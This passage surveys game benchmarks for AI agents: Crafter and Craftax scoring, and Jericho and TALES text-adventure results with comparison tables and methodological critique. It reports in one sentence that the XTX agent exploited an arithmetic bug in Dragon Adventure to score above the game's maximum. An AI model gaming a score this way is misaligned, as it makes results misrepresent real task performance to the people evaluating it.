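Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) object in *Craftax* that the limit has made Crafter largely a test of sample efficiency, or how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience. They note that the standard Atari protocol allows 200 million steps per game, and that the makers of a test based on the dungeon game *NetHack* suggest a billion.

The protocol does not suit a language model that never trains in the game. Such a model has no training episodes, so researchers can only calculate its success rates from test episodes, and its score includes none of the early failures that lower a trained agent's score. Crafter's download page on PyPI has a separate table for entries that draw on outside knowledge, with zero steps of interaction recorded for both human players and SPRING, the GPT-4 agent described earlier.

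SPRING earned about the same return as DreamerV3, a trained agent, but its Crafter score was nearly twice as high (27.3 versus 14.5). SPRING may have unlocked a wider range of achievements, but some of the gap is probably because DreamerV3's return is measured at the end of training, while its score is averaged over all of training.

The score is also sensitive to small samples. If a language model chooses one action at a time, a million steps would require a million calls to it, so researchers tend to test far fewer episodes. With ten episodes, the success rate for diamonds can be 0% or 10% but nothing in between. If a model had a score of 27 and no diamonds, one lucky diamond in those ten episodes would raise its score to about 30, but would raise its average progress by less than half a percentage point.

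### The first results

In 2021, Hafner trained three agents using the game's reward. DreamerV2 uses a world model, PPO adjusts its policy directly, and Rainbow estimates the future reward of each action and usually picks the highest. He also tested an agent that picks actions at random, and two agents, Plan2Explore and RND, that receive no reward from the game and seek out new situations. He trained each learning agent ten times with different seeds, and every run took less than a day on a single graphics processor.

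| Player | Crafter score (%) | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5 | 14.3 |
| DreamerV2 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| PPO | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Rainbow | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Plan2Explore (no reward) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| RND (no reward) | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Random actions | 1.6 | 2.1 |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The scoreboard on PyPI lists later agents that scored up to 19.4 under the same million-step limit, and one that scored 21.8 by also using knowledge of how the game's rewards are structured.

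The human data come from five experts, who read the instructions, practiced for several hours and played 100 games between them. They unlocked all 22 achievements in 5 of the games and reached a diamond in 12. The success rates for individual achievements show where people and agents got stuck:

| Achievement | Random actions | DreamerV2 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake up | 93.6% | 92.8% | 73% |
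| Place plant | 44.6% | 84.4% | 24% |
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Make wood pickaxe | 0.3% | 59.6% | 100% |
| Collect stone | 0.0% | 42.7% | 100% |
| Make stone pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.2% | 78% |
| Place furnace | 0.0% | 1.8% | 32% |
| Collect iron | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53% |
| Make iron pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26% |
| Collect diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12% |
| Eat plant | 0.0% | 0.1% | 8% |

DreamerV2 collected stone in 43% of its episodes but made a stone pickaxe in only 0.2%. The pickaxe requires 1 stone and 1 wood, so the agent probably had trouble keeping some wood and getting back to a table. The human players collected iron in 53 games but placed a furnace in only 32. They made an iron pickaxe in 26 games and found a diamond in almost half of those.

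The human score of 50.5 understates what people can do. The experts planted saplings and unlocked "wake up" less often than the random agent did, although neither is difficult, so they may not have been trying to unlock everything in every game. Most of their games were also short. In the first four of the five 20-game groups in Hafner's published logs, games lasted 600 steps on average, while the three perfect games lasted 1,655, 2,336 and 2,777 steps. An experiment that stops after 1,000 steps therefore gives an agent much less time than these players took to finish a perfect game.

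The human return of 14.3 cannot be an average over all 100 games, because the success rates add up to 13.9 achievements per game and the return can't be higher than the number of achievements. The script that calculates the return appears to use only one game from each of the five groups, which would explain the difference. Studies that use 14.3 as the human benchmark therefore set it slightly too high.

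Hafner also trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps to see what else it would learn. It occasionally made iron tools. It built bridges across lakes, dug shelters and closed the entrances with stones, and blocked skeletons' arrows. Sometimes it planted many saplings and defended them, which gave it a steady supply of food. These behaviors were neither programmed nor directly rewarded. They suggest that the agents' scores in 2021 were low in good part because training was limited, and not only because of the agents' designs.

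### The skills that Crafter is meant to test

Hafner argues that Crafter tests many abilities in a single game, where earlier benchmarks needed a separate game for each. He names seven challenges:

- **Exploration.** The player has to explore widely, because many achievements are independent of one another, and deeply, because others depend on a long chain of earlier ones.
- **Generalization.** Every map is new, and the same creatures and materials turn up in different surroundings and at different times of day.
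- **Reusable skills.** Finding food, fighting and gathering wood are useful again and again.
- **Credit assignment.** The agent has to work out which earlier actions led to a reward. Planting a sapling pays off only hundreds of steps later, when the player eats the plant.
- **Memory.** The player has to remember where the lakes are and which parts of the map it has already searched for iron and diamonds.
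- **Representation.** The agent has to find the meaningful objects in an image.
- **Survival.** Hunger, thirst and monsters rule out doing nothing as a strategy.

The design of the game supports each of these claims, but Hafner did not test the abilities separately. He considered sorting the 22 achievements into categories such as memory, generalization and exploration, so that researchers could report a score for each. He decided against it because the sorting would be subjective, and he expected the categories to become clearer as more people used the game.

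The achievements are hard to sort because a single one can require several abilities. To eat a plant, an agent has to discover that grass yields saplings, protect the plant, and stay alive and nearby for 300 steps. An agent that never eats one could be failing at any of these. Unlike the total score in a text adventure, the success rates show which achievements an agent misses, but researchers still have to watch the games to find out why.

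What the game tests also depends on what the agent is given. An agent that reads a list of nearby objects does not have to interpret an image, and one that has the recipes in its prompt does not have to discover them. Giving an agent both removes much of the exploration and nearly all of the representation in Hafner's list from the test, but the agent still has to find things on the map, remember them and survive.

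### Craftax-Classic

Crafter runs in ordinary Python, which is slow for reinforcement learning. Matthews and colleagues rewrote it in JAX, a system for running Python code on graphics processors. Their version, Craftax-Classic, runs thousands of games at once on the same processor that trains the agent. Its best rate in their speed test was about 406,000 steps per second, about 257 times the original's 1,580.

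Craftax-Classic keeps the 22 achievements, the 17 actions, the 9 × 7 view and the rewards. The differences are small:

- JAX needs to know the size of every list in advance, so the game allows at most three zombies, three cows, two skeletons, three arrows and ten growing plants at a time. Matthews and colleagues say that the original rarely shows more creatures than this at once.
- It generates its maps with a slightly different noise function, and they look much like Crafter's.
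- It can describe the view to the agent as a list of 1,345 numbers instead of an image. This version runs about ten times as fast, and it removes the need to interpret pixels.

Craftax-Classic is easier than Crafter in one respect when agents receive numerical input, so a study that uses Craftax-Classic should state which input its agents received.

Crafter is hard to learn with little practice but much easier with a lot more. Using the extra speed, Matthews and colleagues trained PPO for a billion steps, the equivalent of more than six years of continuous human play, in under an hour on a single graphics processor. It reached about 90% of the maximum return and reliably unlocked every achievement except collecting a diamond, which it did fairly often, and eating a plant, which it did very rarely. In Hafner's experiments, the same kind of algorithm had a return of 4.2 out of 22 with a thousandth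 of the practice. The inputs and settings were also different, but most of the improvement probably came from the extra practice.

Because PPO had come so close to solving the game, Matthews and colleagues also made a harder one, called Craftax. It has nine floors, 65 achievements and 43 actions, and adds magic, armor and potions whose effects change from one episode to the next. Its scores are not comparable with those from Crafter or Craftax-Classic. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reports that, as of November 2025, the best agent averaged 18% of the maximum reward.

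## Learning, search and language models compared on Jericho

Researchers have used Jericho to compare agents that learn by trial and error, agents that search ahead and agents built around a language model. Most of these studies report a score out of 350 on *Zork I*. The scores range from 0 to more than 150, but the agents had different amounts of help and practice, and some studies report the average score while others report the best.

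### The first baselines

The Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN) is an algorithm for games that offer a menu of choices. Hausknecht and colleagues adapted it to Jericho by using the list of valid actions as the menu. At each step, the network takes as input the game's latest reply, the room description and the player's inventory. For every command a on the list, it estimates Q(o, a), the expected total future reward from giving that command after observation o. It then picks a command at random, with much higher probability for those with high estimates.

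During training, the algorithm moves each estimate toward a target based on what happened next:

target for Q(o, a) = r + γ × max Q(o′, a′)

Here r is the reward, o′ is the next observation, and the maximum is over the commands available there. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Repeated updates gradually pass credit back to earlier moves. In the living room of *Zork I*, the player earns 25 points only for going down through the trap door. If γ is 0.9 and no later points count, the target for opening the trap door is 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, and the target for pushing the rug off it is 0.9 × 22.5, or about 20. The agent must complete the whole sequence by chance at least once before it can learn these values.

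Template-DQN writes its own commands. It estimates a value for each template, for each word that could fill the first blank, and for each word that could fill the second. In *Zork I*, that makes 237 + 697 + 697 = 1,631 estimates, instead of one for each of 115 million commands. But it rates templates and words independently, so it can combine the top-rated template, "take ___", with the top-rated word, "north", into the useless command "take north". During training, the valid-action list shows the network which templates and words it should have rated highly.

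NAIL follows hand-written rules. It builds a map of places and objects, reasons about which commands work, and uses a language model to help decide how to handle unfamiliar objects. It plays each game only once, without training or handicaps.

Hausknecht and colleagues tested all three on 32 games, along with an agent that picked at random from 11 common commands, such as "north" and "take all".

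| Agent | How it chooses a command | Average normalized score | *Zork I* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | From 11 fixed commands | 1.8% | 0 |
| NAIL | By hand-written rules | 4.9% | 10.3 |
| Template-DQN | Fills in a template | 6.1% | 9.9 |
| DRRN | From the valid-action list | 10.7% | 32.6 |

The 2020 version of the paper lists DRRN's average as 1.7%, which would put it below the random agent. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the DRRN scores in the same paper average a little over 10% and the 2019 version gives 10.7%.

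DRRN and Template-DQN read the same text, so DRRN's lead probably comes mostly from having the list of valid actions during play. NAIL did well for an agent with no practice, scoring 13.3 points on *Deephome* to DRRN's 1, but its makers had developed it on many of the same games. No agent scored any points on five of the games, including *Anchorhead* and *9:05*.

### Knowledge graphs, proposed commands and staged exploration

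KG-A2C, by Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, records the game world in a knowledge graph, a set of linked facts such as "you – have – lantern". After every move, a text-analysis program extracts new facts from the game's reply. The graph helps the agent judge its situation and limits the words that can fill a template's blanks to the names of things the agent has come across, apart from an occasional random addition. The agent chooses a template first, then words to suit it, which avoids Template-DQN's problem with "take north".

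With the same handicaps, KG-A2C matched or beat Template-DQN on 23 of 28 games. *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2025) reports a score of 40.2 on *Zork I* for a stricter variant that can only give valid commands.

KG-A2C still needs the valid-action list during training. *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with CALM, a language model that suggests commands. CALM is GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, trained further on 426 transcripts of people playing 590 text adventures, none of which were in the test. It reads the last two observations and the command between them, then proposes 30 commands. DRRN learns which of these earn points in the game being played. In the living room of *Zork I*, CALM's suggestions include "move rug", "open case" and "turn on lantern".

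Across 28 games, CALM with DRRN had an average normalized score 69% higher than the best earlier method that played without the list of valid commands. On eight games, it also beat agents that had used the list. In *Inhumane*, for example, it scored 25.7 of 90 points, compared with 3 for KG-A2C. Records of people playing other text adventures can therefore help an agent guess which commands are worth trying in a new game, but the agent still needed a million steps of practice in each game to learn how to use those commands.

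Another difficulty is that an agent may find a good route once and be unable to repeat it. Tuyls, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games*, addressed this with XTX, short for eXploit-Then-eXplore, which splits each episode into two phases:

1. **Return.** The agent samples some of its past episodes, favoring high scores and, among equal scores, short routes. A network learns to imitate them and leads the agent back to the edge of what it has explored.
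2. **Explore.** Once the agent has matched the best sampled score, or has played as long as the longest sampled route, a second network takes over. This network resembles DRRN but adds a curiosity bonus. It tries to guess which command led from one observation to the next, and earns extra reward when its guess is poor, so it seeks out commands whose effects it has not yet learned.

Even in the first phase, the exploring network influences each choice with a weight of 1/(2T), where T is the maximum episode length. With T = 50, the weight is 1%. When Tuyls and colleagues removed this influence, the agent got completely stuck in *Zork I*.

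Across three training runs, the full XTX agent averaged 103.4 points on *Zork I* over its last 100 episodes and 152.7 in its best episode. DRRN averaged 40.3 and 55.0 under the same conditions. When the researchers turned on the game's randomness, the thief could appear anywhere, which made a memorized route less useful. XTX's average fell to 67.7, while DRRN's stayed at about 41.

XTX's average normalized score over 12 games was 56.3%, against 29.5% for DRRN. Jericho's search missed commands needed for progress in eight of the games, so Tuyls and colleagues added them from walkthroughs. In *Dragon Adventure*, XTX exploited a bug in the game's arithmetic and averaged 96.7 points, although the maximum score is 25. The overall average appears to count this as 100%, since the other 11 games average about 52%.

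### Playing with the text hidden

These agents all read English, but their scores do not show whether they understand it. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tested this in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* by removing the meaning from the text. They trained the normal form of DRRN and two altered forms on 12 games, all using the valid-action list.

In the first altered form, the agent saw only the name of its location, such as "Living Room", but could still read the commands. In the second, a hash function turned each observation and command into a number, which determined a fixed list of random values that the network received instead of the text. Identical texts produced the same values, but changing a single word produced completely different ones. "Open trap" became something like 0x16bb, and nothing connected it to "open case" or to a description of a trap door, so a person would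 find the game nearly unplayable.

The researchers trained each agent three times per game, for 100,000 steps on eight copies of the game at once. They also tried a version of DRRN with the curiosity bonus that XTX later used. This version had to reconstruct commands in words during training, to help it keep more of the text's meaning.

| What the agent received | Average normalized score at the end of training | Average of the best scores reached | *Zork I*, end of training |
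|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 21% | 38% | 39.4 |
| Location name only | 12% | 35% | 29.0 |
| Meaningless codes | 25% | 39% | 35.5 |
| Full text, with bonus and reconstruction | 23% | 40% | 43.1 |

The agent with meaningless codes had the highest average at the end of training. It did worse than ordinary DRRN on only one game, *Zork I*, and on *Pentari* it scored 51.9, almost twice DRRN's 26.5.

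The codes work because they still let DRRN recognize a situation it has been in before, which does not require the meaning of words like "rug" or "trap door". The game's world is fixed, and the list of valid actions is short enough for the agent to memorize which action led to points last time. The location name alone is not enough to identify a situation, since the living room has the same name before and after the player moves the rug.

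The researchers had fixed the random seed, which makes memorizing easier, so they also ran each game once with a seed that changed between episodes. Average scores fell to around 17% for the normal, coded and bonus versions alike, so the codes were still about as good as the text.

A high score from an agent trained this way is therefore weak evidence that it understands language. DRRN may have used some of the meaning when it had the text, but it did not need to. The result applies less directly to a frozen language model, which has no long training period in which to memorize codes. But if the model's training data included a walkthrough, its score could also come partly from memory.

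Yao and colleagues suggest that fixed codes may even make learning easier, because a network that is still learning to read keeps changing how it represents each situation. But they also found that meaning helped when they kept the part of each network that had learned to read *Zork I* and retrained the rest on *Zork III* for 10,000 steps. The version with the bonus scored about 1 point out of 7, more than twice what any agent had reached after 100,000 steps of training on *Zork III* alone. The coded version scored about 0.3, the same as starting from scratch, and ordinary DRRN scored lower still.

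They mainly recommend changing the test. An agent that must write its own commands, as CALM does, cannot rely on memorizing a short list, and testing an agent on games it did not train on keeps it from relying on situations it has already seen. Most later comparisons on Jericho still gave agents the valid-action list and tested them on the games they had trained on.

### Tree search with a language model

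Shi and colleagues combined a language model with Monte-Carlo tree search. Their method, MC-DML, searches from the current position and, at each point, tries the command with the highest value of:

Q(s, a) + C × π(a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average reward that followed command a in earlier trials from position s. N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a there, and C sets the balance between the two terms. The language model, GPT-3.5, supplies π(a), the probability that it would choose a from the list of valid actions. The search therefore starts with commands to which GPT-3.5 assigns a high probability, and gives that probability less weight as it tries a command more often.

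MC-DML also has a memory for failures. When a trial ends in the player's death, GPT-3.5 writes a short lesson, such as "Ensure you have a light source before entering dark areas". The model reads up to three of these lessons when it rates commands in later trials from the same starting position.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the effect with the living room of *Zork I*. Opening the trap door soon leads to points, but a player who goes down without a light dies in the dark. Taking the lantern earns no points right away. Without the lessons, the search assigned the trap door a slightly higher value than the lantern (13.02 against 12.66) and opened it. With them, it tried the lantern 252 times and the trap door 21 times, and took the lantern.

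MC-DML averaged 48.7 points on *Zork I* over three runs. Without the lessons it averaged 38.3. GPT-3.5 on its own, choosing from the same list, scored 0. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model did not know the walkthrough, at least with the prompt they used. The zero also shows that much of MC-DML's score comes from the search, which can undo a fatal mistake and try something else.

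MC-DML matched or beat the other language-model and tree-search methods on eight of nine games. It earned all 70 points in *Pentari* and scored 67 on *Deephome*, where the best earlier tree-search score was 35. It needed only one round of search, while earlier tree-search methods had alternated between searching and training a network for four rounds. But Shi and colleagues did not compare it with XTX, which had averaged more than twice MC-DML's score on *Zork I* three years earlier.

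### Returning to promising positions

*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) introduces GLoW, which uses a language model to decide both where to explore and how. Like XTX, GLoW returns to a promising position and explores from there. It does not train a network, and it has a budget of only 1,000 steps per game.

GLoW stores the positions it has reached and its five best episodes. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads those episodes and picks out important positions. It gives each one a value for the points already earned from there and another for the points it might still lead to. A cellar where several good episodes ended in death may have a low achieved value but a high potential one, because getting past the danger could open up new areas. The model weighs both values when it chooses a position to return to, and GLoW gets there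 by replaying the recorded commands.

The agent then explores from that position three times, for up to 50 steps each. After each attempt, the model compares it with the others and writes down which choices helped and why. For example, if only the attempts that began by taking the sword got past a troll, the model can credit the sword even though picking it up earned no points. Kim and Hwang borrowed this idea from the advantage function in reinforcement learning, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the average outcome from the same position.

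Kim and Hwang compared GLoW with four other language-model methods on ten games, with three runs of each. All five methods used the same model and number of steps, and all received the valid-action list as a suggestion but could type other actions. GLoW had the highest score on seven games. It scored 73.0 on *Zork I*, where the next best method scored 51.7, and 73.7 on *Ludicorp*, where the next best scored 32.0.

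These two leads are large compared with the differences between runs, but others are not. On *Deephome*, GLoW scored 75.0 with a spread of 8.7 between runs, while Intelligent Go-Explore, which also returns to earlier positions, scored 71.3 with a spread of 4.9. Kim and Hwang tried one to five attempts per position on six of the test games and chose three attempts because that gave the best results overall, which may slightly inflate GLoW's scores.

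The other three methods started every episode from the beginning and stopped after 50 steps, so they could not earn points that lie more than 50 commands into a game. *Zork I* takes about 400 commands to finish. Part of GLoW's advantage over them therefore comes from being able to continue from where it left off. Intelligent Go-Explore can do this too but scored only 44.3 on *Zork I*, so how GLoW chooses positions to continue from and learns from its attempts seems to matter as well.

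One of the three, Reflexion, learns from repeated attempts, as do newer agents such as EvoTest, JitRL and EARN.

### Searching inside a learned model

MC-DML searches by playing the real game and returning to saved positions, which is impossible in a setting without them. *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) instead searches in a learned world model, which predicts lists of numbers rather than text. The agent simulates 25 continuations before each move, then gives one command in the real game.

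A language model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, advises on the first move of each search only. The first move starts from text that the language model can read, but the imagined positions after it have no text. PriorZero averages the two sets of probabilities:

P(a) = ½ × P_world model(a) + ½ × P_language model(a)

In an example from *Detective*, the agent kept walking north into an empty closet and back out. The world model still gave "north" a probability of 0.59 and "west" 0.24. The language model, which had read that the closet was useless, gave "north" 0.02 and "west" 0.95. Averaging the two models' probabilities gives about 0.31 for "north" and 0.60 for "west", so the search began by favoring "west", the way out.

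PriorZero also trains the language model. It updates the language model 200 times after every 2,000 updates of the world model. These updates make a command more likely if it turned out better than the world model had predicted. With a frozen language model, the agent learned quickly at first but then leveled off. When the researchers trained both models from the start, performance on *Zork I* collapsed, probably because the language model was learning from a world model that was still untrained. They ran the failed variants only once each, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

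Xiong and colleagues tested PriorZero on *Detective*, *The Acorn Court*, *Omniquest* and *Zork I*, with three runs of about 50,000 steps. They compared it with UniZero, which has the same world model and search but no language model. PriorZero reached high scores sooner on *The Acorn Court* and *Omniquest*, and finished with a higher score on *Zork I*. On *Detective*, UniZero led early but PriorZero later overtook it. These results are good evidence that guidance from a language model helps this kind of agent. They are little evidence of how PriorZero compares with XTX, MC-DML or GLoW, because the main Jericho experiment compares it only with UniZero.

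### Which comparisons hold up

The four most recent agents differ in nearly everything that affects a score. The step counts for XTX and MC-DML are Kim and Hwang's estimates.

| | XTX | MC-DML | GLoW | PriorZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid-action list | Must choose from it | Must choose from it | Optional suggestion | Must choose from it |
| Location and inventory at every step | Yes | Yes | No | Not specified |
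| Return to earlier positions | By imitating past play | By restoring the game | By replaying commands | Not needed |
| Steps per game | About 800,000 | About 400,000 | 1,000 | About 50,000 |
| Number of games | 12 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| *Zork I* score | 103.4 average, 152.7 best | 48.7 average | 73.0 best | Learning curves only |

Only *Zork I* and *Detective* appear in all four studies. The choice of games also has a large effect on averages, so an average normalized score means little without the list of games. DRRN averaged 10.7% over Hausknecht and colleagues' 32 games but 21% in the blindfolded study, which left out games where DRRN could not score. Tuyls and colleagues used the same 12 games as the blindfolded study, with their added commands and a newer version of Jericho, and DRRN averaged 29.5%.

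Old baseline scores can also make a new method look better than it is. Shi and colleagues and Kim and Hwang both list DRRN's *Deephome* score as 1, the figure from the original Jericho study. DRRN scored 57 when Yao and colleagues retrained it for the blindfolded experiment, and 58.8 in Tuyls and colleagues' study. GLoW's 75.0 and MC-DML's 67 are still higher, but by a much smaller margin.

Kim and Hwang report that GLoW had the best score of all the methods, including the trained agents, on three of the ten games. However, they give GLoW's score as the highest it reached at any point, and compare it with XTX's average at the end of training. Tuyls and colleagues also published XTX's highest scores, which allow a fairer comparison on the eight games that both studies used:

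| Game | GLoW, best | XTX, average | XTX, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Enchanter* | 61.7 | 52.0 | 66.7 |
| *Zork I* | 73.0 | 103.4 | 152.7 |
| *Zork III* | 4.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| *Deephome* | 75.0 | 77.7 | 92.3 |
| *Ludicorp* | 73.7 | 78.8 | 91.0 |
| *Balances* | 16.7 | 24.0 | 26.7 |
| *Pentari* | 30.0 | 49.6 | 60.0 |
| *Detective* | 310.0 | 312.2 | 340.0 |

When both columns show the best score, XTX is ahead on all eight games. Commands from walkthroughs may have helped it on six of them, but it had none for *Zork I* or *Detective*. On that comparison, GLoW would be the best method only on *Zork: The Undiscovered Underground* (listed as "ztuu"), which XTX's makers did not test. Some earlier researchers left that game out because an agent can score unlimited points by repeating certain actions.

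GLoW's efficiency is more convincing. With 1,000 steps, it reached about 80% of XTX's best score on *Deephome* and *Ludicorp* and about half on *Zork I*, where XTX had about 800 times as much practice. It also beat DRRN's best *Zork I* score in Tuyls and colleagues' study, 55.0. The 1,000 steps exclude anything GPT-4.1 mini had already learned about these games from its training text, and they appear to exclude GLoW's replayed commands too.

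Comparisons within a single study are the most reliable, because the agents play the same games with the same help. In those comparisons, XTX's staged exploration clearly improved on DRRN, the written lessons improved MC-DML's search, and GLoW scored higher with GPT-4.1 mini on *Zork I* and *Ludicorp* than the simpler methods did. Comparing *Zork I* scores across studies is much less informative. MC-DML scored 48.7 and Kim and Hwang's ReAct agent scored 48.3, but MC-DML used an older model and hundreds of thousands of steps of search, while the ReAct score is the best of 20 short attempts.

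## How well language models play Jericho without help

Most of the agents in the previous comparisons had a list of valid actions, a search procedure or many thousands of steps of practice. TALES, the suite of text games by Cui and colleagues, removes all three. The model gets none of the aids that Jericho calls "handicaps" and has to write every command itself. In the December 2026 version of the study, the best models earn about a quarter of the available points in 100 steps, and GPT-6 Astra earns two-thirds in 500 steps.

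### The test and the scores at 100 steps

TALES has 122 tasks, and 54 of them are Jericho games. The other 68 come from four collections of synthetic text games:

- 10 cooking games from TextWorld, the hardest with 12 locations and a recipe of three ingredients
- 16 short games from TextWorldExpress, a faster version of TextWorld with a stricter parser
- 12 household tasks from ALFWorld
- 30 school science tasks from ScienceWorld, such as melting lead

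All models get the same minimal prompt, which doesn't list valid actions, command patterns or the rules of the game. Each model normally plays each game five times, with a different random seed and 100 steps per run. The score is the highest point total reached during the run, as a percentage of the maximum, even if the model loses points later. Cui and colleagues tested 76 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. They tested OpenAI's o3, for example, at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

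Every task counts equally in the overall TALES score, so the score depends mostly on the synthetic games. Claude Opus 5 scores 63.9 overall, and about 54 of those points come from outside Jericho. The table shows Jericho and the synthetic games separately. The synthetic averages are calculated from the published overall and Jericho scores.

| Player | 68 synthetic tasks | 54 Jericho games, 100 steps |
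|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough | 100 | 58.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 24.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 (one run per game) | 97 | 22.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97 | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97 | 16.9 |
| o3, high effort | 91 | 16.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 83 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 2.3 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 played only Jericho, because the synthetic games no longer separate the strongest models. Both used maximum reasoning effort, while the other models used high effort or less, which may explain part of Astra's lead. Small gaps in the table mean little, because when Claude Opus 4.6 played all the games five times, its Jericho average had a standard deviation of 1.8 points between seeds. Claude Fable 5 played each game only once, so its 0.6-point lead over Opus 5 is effectively a tie.

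Older descriptions of TALES give much lower figures. According to the abstract on Microsoft's *tale suite* project page, the top agents score below 12% on the human-written games, although the results on the same page list o3 at 16.1%. Cui and colleagues put the limit at 15% in another early abstract. The December 2026 text raises it to 25%, but only for runs of 100 steps.

### How the step budget changes the score

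Even a perfect player can't finish *Zork I* in 100 steps, and many of the game's points come late. The table shows the share of the maximum score a player would have after following the walkthrough for a given number of steps. The averages over all games, except those at 100 and 500 steps, are calculated from the study's figures for each game.

| Steps | *Zork I* walkthrough | Average of 54 walkthroughs |
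|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.0% | 31.4% |
| 100 | 29.1% | 58.2% |
| 200 | 41.7% | 74.8% |
| 300 | 77.4% | 86.4% |
| 400 | 100% | 94.3% |
| 500 | 100% | 95.8% |

The *Zork I* walkthrough earns 102 of the game's 350 points in its first 100 steps, 44 in the next 100, and 125 in the 100 after that. A model with 25% of the points at step 100 is therefore close to the walkthrough's pace, but one with only 25% at step 400 is probably stuck.

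The effect is even stronger in games that award their points at the end. In four of the 54 games, the walkthrough has earned no points by step 50 and all of them by step 100. In one of these, listed as "Weapon", none of the 26 highest-ranked configurations scored any points in 100 steps, but Astra and Opus 5.5 both earned full marks in every 500-step run. A model could have solved most of the game by step 100 and still have a score of zero.

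The walkthrough is a useful reference, but models can outscore it because its author may not have collected points in the fastest order. Claude Opus 5 averaged 32.2% on *Zork I* in 100 steps, slightly more than the walkthrough. In *Lost Pig*, the walkthrough reaches at most 85.7%, while Astra reached 100% in all five runs. Partly for this reason, Cui and colleagues divide by each game's maximum score rather than by the walkthrough's score at step 100. Dividing by the maximum also keeps scores comparable between step budgets.

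Earlier models gained little from extra steps. Three of them played *Zork I* for 1,000 steps with the whole history in context. The strongest, o3, improved its score from 13.3% to 20.9%, still below the walkthrough's score after 100 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 15.3% with thinking and 16.9% without. The version without thinking repeatedly typed "quit" after step 479.

By late 2026, the 100-step limit was considerably lowering the best models' scores. Raising it to 500 steps increased GPT-6 Astra's Jericho average from 24.9% to 66.9% and Claude Opus 5.5's from 20.0% to 57.0%. Opus 5.5 earned all 350 points of *Zork I* in all five runs. Both models had their full history in context and could not save, restore or undo. The prompt did not mention the step limit, so neither model could plan around it.

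More steps brought Astra only slightly closer to the walkthroughs, which it trailed by 33 points at 100 steps and 29 at 500. In 29 of the 54 games, none of its five runs reached the maximum score. A walkthrough reaches the maximum within 500 steps in 21 of these, and those 21 games account for 76% of Astra's remaining gap.

Most of the remaining difficulty is in the long games. On the 20 games with a walkthrough that finishes within 100 steps, the published scores after 500 steps average 98% for Astra and 81% for Opus 5.5. On the other 34 games, they average 49% and 43%. Astra's lead therefore comes mostly from being more reliable in short games. In some long games, extra steps and a newer model hardly helped. Astra scored 10.0% on *Sorcerer* and 11.7% on *Spellbreaker* in 500 steps, while the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9.2% and 11.7% in 100.

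Cui and colleagues also looked for signs in a model's first 100 steps that it would benefit from more. They ran seven models for 300 steps, once per game, and Jericho scores rose by up to 16.4 percentage points. The models that gained most were those still reaching new situations late in their runs on the other games in TALES. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. The result is plausible, but seven models is a small sample, and the researchers compared several possible predictors.

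### Rule learning, situated awareness and strategic action

A low score does not explain what went wrong, so TALES also looks at how a model plays. Cui and colleagues divide the ability to play into three competencies:

- **Rule learning** is working out from the game's replies how its world behaves and which commands it accepts, then using that knowledge later.
- **Situated awareness** is keeping track of the current situation, including where the player is and what it is possible to do there.
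- **Strategic action** is choosing what to explore or try next so that the player makes progress toward the goal.

The paper's hand-labeled transcripts include examples of each going wrong. In *Zork I*, Claude 3.5 Haiku typed "pray", read that enough prayer might be answered, and kept praying for 36 steps although nothing changed. In ScienceWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet walked from the workshop to the kitchen and tried to pick up a red wire that was still in the workshop. In another task, the same model searched for lead in a kitchen freezer.

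A program can find failures of the first two kinds automatically. It replays a finished run in the game's simulator and checks each command against the hidden state of the world, which records what the player could do at that moment. It counts repeating a failed command or looping as a failure of rule learning, and losing track of the current situation as a failure of situated awareness. The model never receives the hidden information, so the check does not make the game easier.

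Strategic action is harder to judge because a sensible experiment can look like a wasted move. A player who pushes the rug in *Zork I* might be testing what the game allows, following a hunch or remembering that there is a trap door underneath. Scoring the move with a program would require an assumption about what information the model already had. The researchers therefore studied strategic action by reading transcripts.

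Models with fewer automatically counted failures generally ranked higher, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between failures and overall position. The ten best models averaged between 4.4 and 9.5 failures per game, compared with a median of 32 across all configurations. But a low count does not guarantee good play. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 11.6 failures, fewer than Claude 4 Sonnet's 13.1, but its overall score was 15.5, compared with 54.3 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

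In 28 hand-labeled logs from seven difficult games, Claude 3.5 Haiku made an average of 39.1 reasoning errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 10.9 without thinking and 5.7 with it, yet its overall TALES scores were almost equal (52.1 and 52.5). Avoiding obvious mistakes saves steps, but a model that makes few of them can still fail to find the next useful action.

The main obstacle for language models on Jericho is getting stuck. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, had 40 points in *Zork I* by step 71, then spent its last 30 or so steps in places it had already visited, retrying actions that had not worked.

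### What thinking changes late in a game

Thinking models write out reasoning before each command. Cui and colleagues compared the Jericho runs of five strong configurations that did this with those of five that did not. Each configuration played 54 games five times, for a total of 1,350 runs per group.

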